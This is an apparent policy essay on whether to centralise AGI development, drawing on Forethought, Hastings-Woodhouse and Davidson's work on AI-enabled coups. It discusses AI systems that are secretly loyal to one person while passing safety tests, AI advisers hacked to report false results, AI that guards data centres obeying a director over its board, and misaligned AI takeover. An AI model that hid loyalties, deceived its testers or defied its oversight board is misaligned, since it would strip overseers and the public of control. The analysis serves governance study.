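A merger meant to win a race with China might start that race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that a race has three dangers: losing to the rival, starting a war and losing control of the AI. War becomes more likely if a country fears that its rival will soon be able to find and destroy its missile submarines and mobile launchers. Some analysts doubt that even superintelligence could do this, but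 the fear alone could make a country quick to attack in a crisis. A single project on the verge of a fast takeoff would give its rivals strong reason to fear this.

### Guarding one project against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to protect, more money for security and closer help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target. If the project halves the chance that any one attack succeeds but draws twice as many attacks, the overall chance of a theft hardly changes. The attacks might also start sooner, before the defences are ready. Some weak points, such as employees and buildings, increase with a project's size, so a very large project could have more of them than several smaller ones put together.

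Forethought expects a merger to protect models better against terrorists and other less capable thieves than against China. Making theft harder stops thieves with few resources, but China is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest new motive to steal them.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. That help doesn't require a merger, because a government could provide it to several companies or set strict security standards for all of them. The security case for one project therefore depends on whether the government can protect one site well but not five. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't protect several, but says it has no special expertise in this.

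### Why Forethought leans against a merger

The effect on power is the clearest of the four. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise and commercial motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI than in a competitive market. It would also be closer to the US government, because the president's attention would no longer be divided among several companies.

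Better design could reduce some of this danger. One option is to restrict the central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and require it to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly can survive without offering good products because it has no competitors, so it will offer them only as long as somebody makes it do so.

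Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is probably net bad, because the added concentration of power outweighs a small or uncertain reduction in other risks. It holds this view very tentatively and lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might be unable to keep up. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do, and they had not modelled how the risks trade off. The commenter who compared AI projects to draws from an urn was replying to Forethought's note and gave much more weight to misalignment.

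Forethought disputes the view that a single project is inevitable and the debate therefore pointless. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both still make money. A government can also involve itself through contracts instead of a merger. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, regulators could require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. That rule would undermine the premise that a fast takeoff leaves one project in front.

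### Routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* spells out the worry about power, but it isn't independent support because Forethought published it too. Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that make a coup more likely. AI systems may be openly loyal to one leader. They may appear to serve an institution while being secretly loyal to somebody else. Or a few people may have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

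The head of an AI project could replace the staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the one it builds, and eventually the military could buy systems that have it. By then, the AI may be very good at passing safety tests.

The paper describes six main routes, some of which need a single project more than others:

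| Route | How it would work | What a single project changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | The military deploys AI soldiers that obey one leader, even when the orders are illegal | Not much, because the flaw is in the military's own rules |
| Secret loyalty | Military robots pass their tests but obey somebody outside the chain of command | Outsiders may lack the skill to detect the loyalty, and there is no equally capable rival AI to keep watch |
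| Hacking | Plotters seize or disable many military systems at once | The plotters may be further ahead in hacking, and more of the systems may share the same weaknesses |
| Secret arms build-up | AI designs weapons and robots make them, with no human workers to raise the alarm | The project may be further ahead in weapons research, and fewer outsiders can judge what it is doing |
| Erosion of democracy | A head of state uses AI for election strategy, surveillance and selective prosecutions until no check remains | The head of state has to control only one project, and opponents have weaker AI |
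| Military coup with AI advice | Officers hack the AI adviser that the rest of the military uses and make it report that the coup has already won | More of the military is likely to use the same adviser |

People plotting a coup might not need to control the whole military. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Most democracies have been fairly safe from military coups because soldiers refuse to take part and expect others to refuse too. AI soldiers would remove that protection unless their makers trained them to refuse illegal orders.

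A faster takeoff makes exclusive access more dangerous. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. By the earlier formula for leads, a three-month delay makes the internal model about 1.7 times as capable as the public one if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every half month. The public, the courts and the military would be that far behind the few people with access.

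Having several companies doesn't remove the danger. Davidson and colleagues think executives or officials could attempt a coup even if several companies had similar abilities, particularly if the military had deployed many autonomous weapons. They recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but acknowledge that centralising might reduce racing and improve security.

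### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse does not take a position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. The report asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, and draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Its seven recommendations are:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a dangerous capability. They can also dissent formally, with legal protection.
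2. **Pause protocols.** Development stops at thresholds set in advance, and both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause. The project has to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
3. **Board oversight.** Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models or the expansion of a system's permissions.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
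5. **A geopolitics division.** Specialists follow foreign AI projects and prepare for crises, including theft of a model, threats of military action and an attempt to seize power from inside the project.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, possibly by building controls into AI chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board sets limits on what AI researchers may do, and oversight increases as they speed up the work.

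Most of these measures would help against misalignment as well as abuse of power. The reporting rules also suit a fast takeoff better than a fixed schedule would. A quarterly report might arrive after a 64-fold rise in capability, but reports required after every doubling of effective computing power would come more often as progress sped up. Hastings-Woodhouse models urgent messages on CRITIC, a system US agencies use to warn top officials of threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

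A warning helps only if the person who receives it wants to stop the danger. If the president or the head of the project is planning a coup, warning them sooner makes no difference. The board and the dissent channel matter more in that case because they give other people some power to object.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan from the start what it will do with a decisive advantage. The plan should be non-violent, let adversaries keep their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that such a plan may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

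### Whether the checks would hold

Forethought asked what would concretely stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and said it had seen no plan that came close to answering this. A board can vote to stop a training run, but somebody has to switch off the machines. If AI systems run the data centres and guard the buildings, the board depends on those systems obeying it rather than the project's director.

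Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful. A government can't change a company's terms of service by itself, and people who would lose influence if a check disappeared have reason to defend it. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even imperfect checks could prevent most attempts. Nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on protections now.

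The first of these protections largely disappears in a state-run project, because the government is both the developer and the customer. The others are strongest before the takeoff. Once one group has far better AI than everyone else, its members know who stands to gain, and anyone who might resist has less power to do so. Checks that depend on physical control are therefore likely to last longer than those that depend only on rules. For example, different institutions could own different parts of the computing power, and several of them could hold the keys needed to run the most capable model.

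Checks can weaken even in an ordinary company. In the autumn of 2026, the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, announced that a new compliance chief would report to the board. Within a week, it had put that officer under the chief executive instead, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps* (2026). Nvidia made this change during a federal criminal inquiry into a buyer of its chips, when it had strong reason to look strict.

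### Sharing the project between countries

A multinational project would give several governments a say, which might make a national coup harder and reassure countries that fear being left behind. Davidson and colleagues suggest agreements like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent.

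That precedent isn't very encouraging. The agreement operated during the war, and Britain gave its consent before the United States bombed Japan. But in 1946 Congress cut off most sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, and by 1948 Britain had given up its veto. The United States had the factories and the bombs, so Britain couldn't do much about it. A multinational AI project would need to divide the chips and the models among its members, not just the votes. But dividing them would give thieves more places to attack and might slow emergency decisions.

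A project with global membership would reduce racing more than an alliance of Western countries would. China might see a project that excludes it as no different from the American project it fears. But the more governments take part, the harder it may be for them to agree on what the AI should do.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered a voluntary version of a merger, pledging to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This would remove a rival when racing is most dangerous, without a government having to force anyone.

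However, OpenAI decides whether a rival's values and safety practices are good enough, and whether the rival is that close to AGI. A company that is seven weeks behind and expects to catch up has little reason to concede. The charter also promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but it doesn't explain how to prevent the assisted project from becoming too powerful.

### Weighing takeover against dictatorship

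Some people would accept the risk to democracy because they expect misaligned AI to kill everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this the extinction doctrine. Its proponents think superintelligence may come soon and tend to expect automated research to speed up progress dramatically. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who gave it orders. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI's leaders warned in late November 2026 that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

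A high risk from misalignment supports a merger only if the merger would reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose that merging all the projects cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 12%, but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship from 5% to 15%. Treat these as separate outcomes, and let b be how bad the dictatorship is compared with the takeover. If b is 0.5, dictatorship is half as bad. The expected harm, counting a certain takeover as 100, is

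takeover risk + b × dictatorship risk

| How bad dictatorship is (b) | Harm with several projects | Harm with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21.25 | 15.75 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 25 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 27.5 | 34.5 |

The merger is worthwhile only if b is below 0.8. That limit is the fall in takeover risk divided by the rise in dictatorship risk, or 8 points divided by 10, so it changes with the size of each effect:

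| Assumption | Takeover risk | Dictatorship risk | The merger helps if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% to 12% | 5% to 15% | 0.8 |
| Takeover is less likely to begin with | 8% to 4.8% | 5% to 15% | 0.32 |
| Checks on the project mostly hold | 20% to 12% | 5% to 8% | 2.7 |
| A faster race with China cancels most of the gain | 20% to 18% | 5% to 15% | 0.2 |
| A faster race with China makes takeover more likely | 20% to 22% | 5% to 15% | Never |

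The value of b depends partly on facts about the regime and partly on ethics. People would survive under most dictators and might eventually remove them, unlike in a takeover that killed everyone, which suggests a b below 1. Someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in many different people shaping it might put b close to 1. Someone who expects the regime to inflict cruelty on a vast scale for millions of years, which could be worse than extinction, might put it well above 1.

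Part of the rise in dictatorship risk comes from success at alignment. With several projects, humans avoid an AI takeover 80% of the time, and one in 16 of those cases ends in dictatorship, for a total risk of 5%. At the same rate, cutting the takeover risk from 20% to 12% would raise the dictatorship risk to 5.5%, because humans would stay in charge more often. The other 9.5 points of the rise come from the concentration of power, and better design could reduce them without giving up any of the gain in alignment.

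The two dangers can also increase each other. In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human coup attempt would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If a fifth of the ten extra percentage points of dictatorship risk became AI takeover risk instead, the merger would leave a 14% risk of AI takeover and a 13% risk of dictatorship. The limit on b would fall only slightly, to 0.75.

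### Government moves up to December 2026

The US government has gained influence over AI companies without merging them. In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the order did not merge the leading AI companies. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes an Energy Department platform for scientific research, and Scientific American reported that the order did not specify a budget.

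The US government became more directly involved in AI in 2026. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models, whose rules the administration had not published by mid-October. Emil Michael, a senior defence official on Clayton's task force, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that didn't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget.

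Officials may have considered going further. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* relays a Washington Post report that the defence secretary and his deputy discussed using the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The 1950 law lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete’s Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* reports that the Pentagon denied the discussions happened and that an expert doubted the law allowed the plan. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the same law might let a president reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though that would also be legally contested.

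The government has also bought stakes in private companies. Observer counts $30.8 billion committed to 49 equity and similar deals since January 2025, across several industries. These stakes don't always bring control. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board.

Commentators disagree about whether to nationalize AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes political control as well as state ownership. The companies have asked for binding rules that would apply to all of them. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Anthropic's proposals "regulatory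 capture", because large developers can absorb the cost of such rules and small ones can't. If he is right, regulation could reduce the number of developers even if no government decides to merge them.

China's government already has more influence over its companies than the American government has over its own. Observer describes a decade-old national strategy for joining military and civilian technology, overseen by a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. This influence would make it easier for China to answer an American merger with one of its own, although Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet.

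On 3 December 2026, White House officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The companies remain competitors, but a president who can license their models and restrict their exports has some power over all six.
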